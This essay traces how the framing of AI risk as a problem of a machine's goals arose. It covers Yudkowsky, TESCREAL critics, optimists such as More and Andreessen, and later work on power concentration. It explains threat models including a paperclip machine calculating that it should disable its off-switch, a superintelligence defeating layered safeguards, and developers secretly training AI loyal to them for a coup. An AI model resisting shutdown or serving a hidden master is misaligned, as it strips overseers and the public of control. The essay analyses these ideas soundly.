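Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres ask what drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They group the strands together under the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) Cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions.

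In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Anuja Jaiswal (2025) lists as sources the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on projects and money, and secondary literature on eugenics and transhumanism. Jaiswal claims that the seven ideologies have common roots in eugenics, overlapping communities, a belief in both utopia and apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and great influence in the technology industry. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, builders of AGI use the language of "safety" to evade accountability while harming marginalised groups and centralising power.

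Most of this concerns why people build AGI, and an idea's origins tell us little about whether it is true or why someone adopted it decades later. But Gebru and Torres also object to AGI itself, which they call "unscoped". Developers can test a system built for one task, such as reading X-rays, but nobody can list the tests for a system meant to do everything. Like Yudkowsky, they place part of the danger in the design, but they blame its generality, so their remedy is to build narrower systems. Their objection applies to existing software and doesn't depend on that software having goals.

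Their account fits Yudkowsky badly on one point. Torres, in the encyclopedia article *TESCREAL*, says the ideology requires humanity to build AGI as fast as possible while ensuring that its builders can control it. Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that builders could not control a superintelligence, and he meant his later proposal to give them no special influence over it. Torres's description may fit some AI companies better, in which case they adopted the concern with goals but dropped the part that limited their own power.

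Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh replied in the essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They thought that critics had combined separate philosophies into one reactionary package and attributed it to a cabal of Silicon Valley elites. They agreed that the philosophies had flaws but wanted a left-wing futurism to correct them. They were still discussing the acronym in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), along with the limits of what the programme called bourgeois futurism. Hughes himself doesn't fit the package, since he is a transhumanist who wanted the state to license superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom, whose reasoning matters most here, fit nearly every label, so exceptions like Hughes don't answer the criticism of them.

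Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* gives a more useful reply for this question. Brennan distinguishes what people believe from the assumptions behind their conversations. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite pause in AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who urge delay are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not special, that the future will become strange very quickly, and that AI will do much to determine it. Brennan argues that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the seven ideas as accepting them all, although many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists.

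People now hold the worry without the ideology, so the two are separable, but this doesn't show that anyone would have arrived at the worry in 2001 without the ideology. Brennan's list of shared assumptions also partly supports the critics, because it includes the belief that things will change very quickly, which the technical argument needs.

### How a way of seeing the problem spreads

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the more limited question of how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself. They examined its web forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary student who joins a reading group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. The community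 gives her the books, the colleagues and the definition of the problem without requiring her to adopt extropian politics.

Ahmed and colleagues' study is about recent institutions, so it can't explain Yudkowsky's reasoning, but it shows how a narrow framing could spread even without optimism. A prize competition needs a problem that contestants can solve and judges can mark. Making a machine follow an intention is easier to divide into such problems than preventing three companies from dominating everyone else. This is an inference from the activities Ahmed and colleagues describe, and they do not claim to have measured it. If it is right, funders who did not object to regulation would still have favoured work on goals.

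Separation from universities may have strengthened the effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Someone in a political science department, for example, would probably have asked who owns the AI systems. But computer science had its own restrictions. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, which introduces the journal issue that published both the Ahmed and the Gebru papers, the power, wealth and ideology of a small group of industrialists appear to limit what the field's mainstream publications will print.

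### Life as an engineering problem

Of the critics, Alexander Thomas (2024) comes closest to addressing the framing of AI risk as a problem of specifying goals. In *The Politics and Ethics of Transhumanism*, he writes that transhumanists see life as a tractable problem and bring an "engineering mindset" to it. In his view, they underestimate how complicated our relationship with technology is, and treat it as a tool that logic and rigour can turn to any end. He argues that they also think in abstractions, because they expect changes so radical that present social conditions seem irrelevant. Thomas objects that the changes will happen within those conditions, chiefly advanced capitalism, which will affect who gets the technology and how they use it.

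Thomas's description of the engineering mindset fits Yudkowsky's confidence that a team could design a benevolent machine. It fits less well with Yudkowsky's warning, since he thought superintelligence would be nothing like an obedient tool. Many engineers who have never heard of transhumanism also have these habits of mind. Thomas's remark about social conditions is more useful. Some people may ignore those conditions because they find politics uninteresting, but Yudkowsky had an argument that they would soon stop mattering.

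### The argument from four premises

The rival explanation is that anyone who accepted certain claims about machines would have ended up worrying about goals. The argument reached its familiar form only after 2001, with later papers by Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, but most of its parts were already in Yudkowsky's early work. It has four premises:

1. Intelligence and goals are independent, so a machine can be extremely capable and want almost anything.
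2. Most goals give a machine reason to gather resources and to resist being changed or switched off.
3. One system could quickly outgrow all its rivals, including everyone who might stop it.
4. Human values are hard to write down, so people who try to give a machine good goals will probably leave something out.

The technical argument for focusing on goals starts from the claim that intelligence does not guarantee good ones, so somebody has to supply them. Values are hard to write down, so the goals will probably be slightly wrong. A machine with slightly wrong goals has reason to take resources that people need and to prevent people from correcting it. If it has also become more powerful than everyone else, it succeeds. The outcome then depends on the goals it had at the start, and the obvious remedy is to get those right.

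This is worrying even if the premises are uncertain. If each of the four had an independent 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 24 per cent (0.7⁴). Yudkowsky could therefore work on the problem in 2001 while he still thought that a superintelligence would probably discover what was right.

The premise that intelligence and goals are independent does not require optimism about technology. The philosopher David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that reason alone cannot move anyone to act, and someone who distrusts clever people will easily distrust a clever machine. Optimism makes the premise harder to accept. Thomas says that a fetish for human reason is central to transhumanism, and people who revere reason are tempted to think that enough of it produces goodness, as the young Yudkowsky did.

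The claim about resources and resistance rests on calculation. Suppose a machine has the goal of making paperclips and expects to make a million if it keeps running. There is a 10 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off before it makes any, so its expected total is 900,000. Disabling the switch would take effort worth 1,000 paperclips but raise the expected total to 999,000, so the machine disables it. A machine with the goal of curing patients would do the same, and neither machine needs fear or a love of life to do so. Brennan similarly says that we can turn off an ordinary program that malfunctions, but a misaligned AI won't want us to.

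This assumes that the machine plans ahead and maximises something without limit. A machine whose goal is to make one paperclip today gains little by fighting its owner. A critic could add that the premise attributes the behaviour of a profit-seeking firm to machines in general, which would fit Thomas's view that transhumanism's instrumental thinking reflects capitalism. This may be partly right, since the idea of an agent maximising a quantity comes largely from economics and decision theory. But people of every political opinion use those theories, and critics of capitalism are especially ready to believe that relentless pursuit of one number does harm.

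The belief that human values are hard to write down suits a sceptic better than an optimist. Hibbard trusted governments and still wrote a rule that a machine could satisfy with tiny mannequins. Anyone who agrees with Thomas that transhumanists underestimate complexity should find it easy to accept that human values are hard to write down.

The four premises support the diagnosis, but choosing research as the remedy requires optimism. If values are hard to write down but clever people can manage it in time, a research institute is a sensible response, whereas if nobody can, the same premises are an argument against building the machine. The choice therefore depends on a judgment about the researchers and another about whether anyone could enforce a ban. Yudkowsky made both judgments in the way that suited a person who wanted superintelligence and distrusted governments.

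### The premise that removes everyone else

To see which premise makes the framing narrow, we can deny each in turn and ask what danger remains.

| If this is false | The remaining danger |
|---|---|
| Intelligence and goals are independent | A sufficiently clever machine becomes good, so the danger comes from cruder machines and the people who use them |
| Most goals reward gaining resources and resisting change | A machine with a wrong goal does its job badly, and its owners can switch it off |
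| One system could outgrow all rivals quickly | A machine with a wrong goal can do great harm, but courts, governments, firms and other machines can limit it |
| Human values are hard to write down | Builders can make the machine want whatever they like, so everything depends on who they are |

Without a fast takeoff, goals remain a serious problem but become one among several, and people could learn from the first accidents.

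Whether a law can affect AI depends on how fast AI improves, as some invented figures show. Suppose the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a government takes eighteen months to pass a law. If AI's capability doubles every two years, the leader is about 19 per cent ahead, and AI becomes about 68 per cent more capable before the law passes. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times ahead, and AI becomes about 260,000 times as capable in the same eighteen months. In the first case the law deals with roughly the situation the legislators had in mind, but in the second it has no effect, however wise they were. Even someone who admires institutions will ignore them if he expects the second case.

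The takeoff premise accounts for most of the narrowing because it makes the politics of the period after takeoff irrelevant. Most of what political thinkers know is about how people share power, check one another and correct mistakes in such periods. Yudkowsky came close to admitting this in his dispute with Hibbard.

But a fast takeoff doesn't make politics irrelevant beforehand, when governments might still decide who may build the machine. If the first machine settles everything, its builders matter more than any rulers in history. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2025), a review of the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI, recommends focusing less on the worst possible consequences and more on how AI is embedded in society, because every AI future has to emerge from there. This advice holds even if the takeoff is fast.

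Yudkowsky's answer to Hibbard, that a selfish builder would fail and die with everyone else, assumes that a selfish goal is as hard to specify as a benevolent one. Obedience to one person may be easier. The machine would still have to understand what that person meant, but nobody would have to work out what all of humanity values. If obedience is easier, the difficulty of specifying human values makes power concentration more likely, because builders who cannot write down a benevolent goal will settle for a machine that obeys them. Leaving the builders out is therefore justified by confidence in them or despair of controlling them, not by the four premises.

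### Whether hope made a fast takeoff believable

The idea that AI risk is a problem of specifying goals is older than organised transhumanism. In a 1960 essay quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, warned of the "dominance of the machine". In the same essay, four decades before *Creating Friendly AI*, he wrote that if a machine acts too fast for us to interfere, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. Wiener was not a techno-optimist. He had publicly refused to help the military build missiles, and he warned that a few people might use machines to increase their control over everyone else.

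Wiener's example therefore shows that a critic of technology could come to worry about machines' goals by thinking about machines that act faster than their operators, without supposing that one of them would surpass the rest of the world. He also remained concerned about the danger from powerful people.

Five years later the British statistician I. J. Good supplied that idea. He reasoned that a machine cleverer than any human could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion." He thought people would need to invent nothing more, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good opened his article by saying that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early. His belief that humanity needed the machine gives some support to the suspicion that hope makes a takeoff easier to believe in.

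Yudkowsky also adopted it as good news. In "Staring into the Singularity" he imagined that computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and that AIs then take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. Continued forever, these intervals add up to four years, when computing speed would in theory become infinite.

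The calculation leaves out everything in research except thinking. Suppose half of the original two years goes into building factories, which faster thinking does not speed up. The doublings then take 2 years, 1½, 1¼ and so on, approaching one year each. Ten doublings take about twelve years and make the machines a thousand times faster. That is rapid, but governments and competitors can do a lot in twelve years. Yudkowsky's possible answer was that nanotechnology might replace the factories, but that is another forecast that a hopeful person would accept more easily.

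The order of events slightly supports the critics' explanation, because he accepted the idea of a fast takeoff when he longed for one. But he kept the belief after 2000, when it had become the reason that a mistake would be fatal, and a belief that rested only on wishful thinking should have weakened then. It might still have survived out of habit, as his arguments against regulation did. He also still had some reason to welcome a fast takeoff, since a Friendly AI that took off quickly would end disease and poverty just as fast.

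A good test would ask people about each technical assumption separately, such as how much of AI research must wait for experiments and factories, before they know what their answers imply for the forecast. If enthusiasts and sceptics with the same knowledge gave different answers, their attitudes would be affecting their forecasts. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) usefully asked people to answer from their own picture of the world and not defer to others. But the questions covered what would happen, what would help and which mistakes the field had made, so the answers could not separate people's forecasts from the attitudes behind them. For the people of 2001, the closest substitute for this test would be drafts and private messages that showed how hard they looked for reasons against a fast takeoff.

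Yudkowsky wanted designers to assume the worst, so he could have defended a fast takeoff without believing in it. Someone who hates technology could adopt the premise for the same reason. But a consistent pessimist would also have assumed the worst about who would build the machine and why. Yudkowsky assumed in print that the machine might become unstoppable within hours, and that the cleverest researchers would probably be the most careful. Caution can explain the first assumption but not the second. His hopes for technologists, and his low opinion of the people who might have supervised them, most plausibly affected the result through the second assumption.

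## What happened when optimism about AI faded

Yudkowsky eventually lost his confidence in clever researchers and dropped his opposition to a ban. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *TIME* that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted every country to stop indefinitely.

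His change of mind is a rough natural experiment. If hostility to restriction had kept his attention on the machine's goals, he should have begun to worry about other dangers once he lost that hostility. Such a shift would be good evidence that his politics had narrowed his view, but the lack of one would be weaker evidence that they hadn't, because the framing may have outlasted its cause.

### From designing the machine to forbidding it

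Joy had asked only for inspections, but in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky asked for a moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. He wanted governments to close the big computing centres, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power available for training a system. If a country outside the agreement built such a centre, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it from the air, even at some risk of nuclear war.

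In 2001 Yudkowsky rejected relinquishment because one project that escaped the ban could be fatal. The airstrikes address the same worry. Whether that worry counts against a ban or in favour of a ruthless one depends on how good the alternative looks. If careful researchers have an even chance of building a safe superintelligence before anyone builds a dangerous one, a ban that works one time in five is the worse option. If their chance falls to one in a hundred, the same ban is the better option. Yudkowsky could therefore have come to support a ban without gaining any confidence in governments.

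The Singularity Institute, by now called MIRI, explained its own change in much the same way. In MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the staff said they had become increasingly pessimistic about solving the alignment problem (making an AI's goals match what people want) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI work for a very long time. Public communication and policy were now their top priority. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, said the objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down that work worldwide. That December, in reply to a question from Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum, a MIRI employee said the organisation still did some alignment research, though much less than before.

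One reader of the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) wondered whether staff MIRI might have hired partly for their optimism about alignment could adapt to political work. MIRI had spent two decades looking for a technical solution, and it went on describing the same danger after giving up most of that work. This counts against the idea that it defined the danger to suit its remedy, although a danger that called for a technical solution did suit its skills and its funding appeals.

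In his 2023 plan, Yudkowsky also took up a part of Hibbard's 2003 draft that his surviving replies had not addressed. Hibbard wanted to control powerful learning machines through the few factories that make chips. Yudkowsky now wanted officials to count chips, which they can do without understanding anybody's design. He wanted the cap on chips to fall over the years, because better training methods get more out of the same hardware. If the cap started at 100,000 chips and methods became three times as efficient every year, it would have to be below two chips after ten years to have the same effect (100,000 ÷ 3¹⁰). These figures are invented, but a ban of this kind clearly can't last forever, and when it stops working, his old fear of one person in a basement returns.

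Yudkowsky had also changed his mind about whose judgment to trust. Friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard about the risk of extinction, they tended to say that perhaps nobody should build such a machine. He called this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the risk seriously. In 2003 he had scorned voters' indignation, while Hibbard had argued that frightened voters would support control.

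### The danger Yudkowsky describes now

Yudkowsky still thinks the danger is a machine with the wrong goals, but he no longer expects anyone to design the right ones in time. In *AI Apocalypse*, the religious transhumanist Cannon (2023) summarised the argument Yudkowsky made in *TIME*, that a superhuman AI that does not care for sentient life will probably not do what humans want, and that nobody yet knows how to make an AI care. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

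In January 2026 Yudkowsky defended the title in an online debate with Max More, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg and the futurist Natasha Vita-More, three old acquaintances from the Extropians' mailing list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), which sides with the transhumanists, reports that Yudkowsky again used the paperclip machine to show that an AI can kill people without hating them if it has another use for their atoms.

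Eliezer Yudkowsky now regards Friendly AI as a failed project, because the field went on to build what he calls black boxes. In 2001 he imagined programmers who would choose the machine's goal system and explain it to the machine. Developers of current models instead adjust billions of numbers until the output looks right, and nobody can reliably read the model's aims from those numbers. According to an unsigned summary of the recording, Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), he said that only a very different, transparent technology would offer any chance of success. Seeing how people handled black boxes also made him doubt that they could manage a transparent system. He thinks nobody is in a position to specify an AI's goals, so "specification" is a poor word for his present worry.

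On her event page, *Human AI*, Vita-More rejects the paperclip example because it assumes rigid goals and leaves out the feedback and oversight that affect real systems. According to Stellar Moments' summary, Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, would treat you much as a machine with one objective would.

Yudkowsky is right that having many aims doesn't make a machine kind. But a model trained on human writing may pick up some aims that concern people, and a superintelligence would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep everyone alive. For his conclusion that it would kill everyone to hold, either none of its aims would concern us, or the ones that did would be too distorted to help us. That is a prediction about how training works, and the paperclip thought experiment can't settle it.

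Sandberg thought that messy systems with changeable objectives might be safe enough behind several imperfect safeguards. Five safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in 100,000, provided their weaknesses are unrelated. That calculation would not hold for a machine that searches for the weaknesses. Sandberg conceded that the safeguards would eventually fail, but he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how long that would take.

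Yudkowsky's view remained as narrow as ever on who builds and owns AI. In 2003 he had dismissed the danger from selfish builders because he thought only decent people could acquire the skill. Twenty years later he thought nobody had the skill, and he wrote in *TIME* that superhuman AI "can have no true owner" and that governments should not treat it as a contest between nations. On either view, it hardly matters who builds the machine. His confidence in technologists had seemed the most likely way for his optimism to narrow his view, but he still left out the owners after he lost that confidence.

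Yudkowsky's earlier neglect of the owners is still hard to explain on technical grounds. Someone who thinks nobody can control a superintelligence has a good reason to ignore would-be dictators. But in 2001 and 2003 Yudkowsky thought a skilled team could choose an AI's values, so the team's character should have worried him a great deal. Optimism could have contributed to his neglect then, and the events of 2023 don't rule that out.

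He did not turn against technology in general. The one exception to the ban he considered in *TIME* was for AI trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology, and he would have given it up if it complicated the ban. In the 2026 debate he still had some hope for making humans cleverer. He thought a person who starts out friendly can be checked for friendliness as she becomes more intelligent, in a way that a newly built AI cannot. Stellar Moments also reports his suggestion that a hundred "extremely paranoid" people, copied into computers, might carefully improve one of their number and watch for changes. In 2002 he had wanted research on human intelligence, but chose AI partly because of the money and the FDA. He now wanted governments to hold back AI so that work on human intelligence could catch up, which is closer to Bostrom's policy than to the selective support he once favored.

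Enforcing a halt to AI would itself concentrate power. Yudkowsky described a case in which the United States and China agree to stop, North Korea refuses, and the two powers bomb its computing centres with conventional weapons. Max More objected that only top-down control of the whole world could prevent AI, and that such control would threaten human freedom. The computer scientist Mark Miller has a similar worry. In the recorded discussion *Eliezer Yudkowsky vs Mark Miller*, he argued for spreading power out and preserving human institutions as AI develops. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky would count the bombing as a success if humanity survived, even if a conventional war followed.

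### The optimists who stayed optimistic

More still holds both attitudes said to have narrowed AI risk. Cannon summarises a 2023 article in which More called the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea". More expected China and Russia to ignore it, and expected better hardware to accumulate during the pause, so that AI would advance faster once it ended. He also thought delay would hold back medicine and life extension. He did, though, favour keeping powerful AI away from dangerous systems, and preferred special-purpose AI to general AI.

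He gave two reasons to doubt that a superintelligence would harm humanity. One was comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This holds only if the stronger party can't take what the weaker one owns, and people worry that a superintelligence could. His other reason was that many AIs with conflicting goals would probably compete, so no single one would dominate. Hanson had argued much the same against Yudkowsky in 2008.

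In a second article, More borrowed from the writer Rohit Krishnan a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe. The AI would need to have real intelligence, be an agent, be able to act in the world, be uncontrollable, unique, self-improving and deceptive, and have an alien morality. If all eight are necessary and each has an independent probability of 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.4 per cent (0.5⁸). At 80 per cent each, it is about 17 per cent. But the conditions are not independent. An intelligent, deceptive, self-improving agent is much more likely to be uncontrollable, so some of the probabilities should be higher once other conditions are met.

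David Wood, a British futurist who shares More's hopes for AI, objected to multiplying the probabilities. *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023) argued that AI could go wrong in several separate ways, through hacking, design flaws, bad configuration or unforeseen dealings with other AIs. On that view, each route adds to the total risk. If any one of four independent routes leads to catastrophe and each has a 5 per cent chance, the total is about 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). But Wood also said that a catastrophe would come from two or more bad developments together, so simple addition would overstate the risk.

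More replied three days later in the comments that he had been uneasy about multiplying and had ended up presenting his list of obstacles without doing so. He agreed that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks, but said his list was about the "doom scenario". He was therefore responding to the danger Yudkowsky described, a single self-improving system with alien aims. He considered it improbable, and when Wood raised other risks, he readily admitted that he had said little about them.

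In the same comment, More wanted to hold creators and users of AI accountable through existing liability law, product recalls, contracts and insurance, without a central department of AI. He cited American nuclear regulation as an example of what such agencies become, and the economist Gordon Tullock on the incentives of officials. He pointed out that the measures in his essay would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, so nobody could fairly accuse him of wanting speed regardless of the consequences. These measures suit the dangers that Wood listed much better than the extinction risk More was answering, because a court can award damages after a hacked system ruins a hospital but could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

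The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen went further than More and denied that there was any danger from a machine's goals. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he argued that an AI "doesn't want, it doesn't have goals", because it is not alive. He described it as code that people build, own and control, and thought it no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But a program can compare the results of different actions without being alive, so to refute the argument about goals, Andreessen would have had to show that developers won't build such programs. Even if he is right that people own and control AI, readers may reasonably ask which people do.

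That October he published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that named certain "bad ideas" as enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which includes existential risk, the precautionary principle, tech ethics and risk management. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* reports his argument that impeding AI amounts to killing the people it would have saved. In a passage copied by AI for Less Suffering, he claimed that the precautionary principle was invented to stop civilian nuclear power, though historians more often trace it to West German clean-air policy in the 1970s. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto as a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism.

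The argument about lost lives resembles More's reply to Joy in 2000, but More had conceded that a runaway superintelligence would be a real threat and asked for measures against it. Andreessen listed the idea of existential risk among his enemies. If the goal-specification framing is comfortable for people who dislike restriction, these two positions are more comfortable still, because More thinks the danger improbable, Andreessen thinks it a superstition, and neither needs a research programme on goals. The framing can't have been very comforting by 2023 either, when its most prominent defender was calling for airstrikes.

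### Dangers from obedient machines

Other writers have shifted attention from the machine's own goals to the people who might control it. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues partly from the number of people that large undertakings need. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. Anyone who wants to do something big has to persuade many people that it is at least acceptable, and those people can refuse. A small group with a workforce of AIs could do without them.

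The most direct route to power is a coup, and 80,000 Hours describes three ways for somebody to gain control of enough military AI to stage one:

- An official orders systems that obey him personally, whatever the law says.
- A developer secretly trains a system to serve him. If it then helps to build its successors, they may inherit the loyalty, and the army eventually buys them.
- A company or country with much better hackers takes over many military systems at once.

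Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the case for taking such coups seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written at Forethought, a research group with roots in effective altruism. Davidson had earlier studied how fast AI might speed up AI research, so his concern about power did not come from doubting a rapid takeoff. 80,000 Hours also cites runaway progress as one reason to fear AI's owners, because it could put one developer far ahead of everyone else.

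This qualifies the argument that the forecast of a fast takeoff accounts for most of the narrowing. People who share the forecast can still focus on the machine's owners. They differ from Yudkowsky today in how hard they think it is to make a machine obey. The LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* opens by supposing that somebody has solved the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its operators want, and asks what happens next, a question that does not arise for those who think alignment is hopeless.

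In a sense, the danger in these cases is still about goals. 80,000 Hours expects the goals people build into AI systems to become the main force shaping the future, and worries that a few people will choose them. Hibbard said nearly the same in 2003.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group at Charles University in Prague, and his colleagues, argues that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A firm replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing so, and a government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated. Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. People gradually lose the wages and bargaining power they might have used to object, without anyone planning it or any machine rebelling.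 Joy had quoted Moravec on the economic part of this argument in 2000.

Researchers disagree about which of these processes matters most. *New 80k problem profile* warns readers not to take the 80,000 Hours article it announces as a consensus. Among those who fear a deliberate seizure of power, some worry mostly about the head of an AI company and others about a head of state. Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that gradual processes deserve attention alongside coups. She wanted several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems, and thought researchers could draw on centuries of thinking about checks and balances.

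The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the focus on one system for a different reason. *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024) argues that a model often lacks the information to determine whether its output will do harm. The same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or an attempt to steal passwords. They therefore wanted much of the defence to happen outside the model, for example in filters on incoming mail. Their argument works well for misuse by people but is less convincing for the machine Yudkowsky fears, which would make its own plans and keep the same purpose from one situation to the next. Both sides could find support in the accidents of 2026, which involved badly configured tests and many agents acting together, as well as what the models were trying to do.

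Wood is a techno-optimist who also worries about AI's owners. He still looks forward to what he calls sustainable superabundance, and he supports regulation where the harm could be global. Wood (2025) calls for much more attention to an "Oligarch Control Problem" alongside the AI control problem, and thinks both will be far easier to solve before the decisive change than after it. Like Hughes, he fits the causal claim fairly well, because he accepts restriction and sees the danger broadly. But Yudkowsky came to accept much harsher restriction without broadening his view of the danger.

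### Counting who works on what

There don't seem to be good figures on whether the field as a whole has widened its view. 80,000 Hours knows of "a few dozen people" at a handful of organisations who work on reducing the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, and even fewer who do so full time. This estimate comes from people who know the field, but they don't explain how they arrived at it. The LessWrong post also says that far too few people work on the subject, and names Forethought, Formation Research and EuroSafeAI as the main groups. Its writer belongs to one of them and admits to advertising it.

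Counts of AI safety staff usually group people by employer or by method, such as interpretability (the attempt to read what happens inside a model) or policy research. A lawyer at an AI governance institute would be counted the same way whether she worked on misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers, or on power concentration, in which the makers act against everyone else. No published count of staff, papers or money seems to separate the two. A useful count would have two readers independently record which problem each paper in a sample addresses. It would also need to include how often the readers agreed, because many papers on monitoring or security bear on both problems.

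For now, organisations' stated priorities are the best substitute. 80,000 Hours treats power concentration as one of the most pressing problems, but its top-rated problem is still a takeover by AI systems that seek power for themselves.

### What else changed after 2001

Attitudes to regulation changed between 2001 and 2026, but AI also improved enormously, so we can't separate the effects of the two on people's later positions. In 2001, programs could follow instructions in ordinary language only within narrow limits, and readers had to imagine both the paperclip machine and the dictator with an obedient superintelligence. Companies now sell systems that follow instructions fairly well, and everybody can see who owns them. That alone might make someone with no opinion about transhumanism worry more about the owners.

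The same improvement may have eased the worry about how to write down human values, since a current model can describe them in detail. Yudkowsky would answer that a machine can describe our values without caring about them. He never doubted that a superintelligence would understand people, so this progress gave him little reason to change his diagnosis, but its speed gave him a strong reason to want more time.

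The membership of the field changed too. Suppose ten founders all believe the danger lies in a single system's goals, and ninety newcomers join, half of whom agree. The share who hold that view falls from 100 to 55 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind. Most newcomers never belonged to the Extropians' list, and many came through effective altruism, computer science departments or government. New funders also had their own priorities, and an organisation that gets money for policy work will hire people who think about institutions. The broadening of the literature on AI risk is therefore weak evidence that the early transhumanists' politics had narrowed their view of the danger.

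By 2026, attitudes to restriction had shifted even among people building the most advanced AI systems. In September, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to the evaluators. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves.

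These proposals do not depend on either diagnosis, since an evaluator inside a company could look for a model with dangerous aims or for an executive secretly training a model to serve him. People with such different histories began asking for restraint within about three years of one another, more likely because of what they saw AI doing than because of transhumanist doctrine. Yudkowsky's change in 2023 may have had a similar cause.
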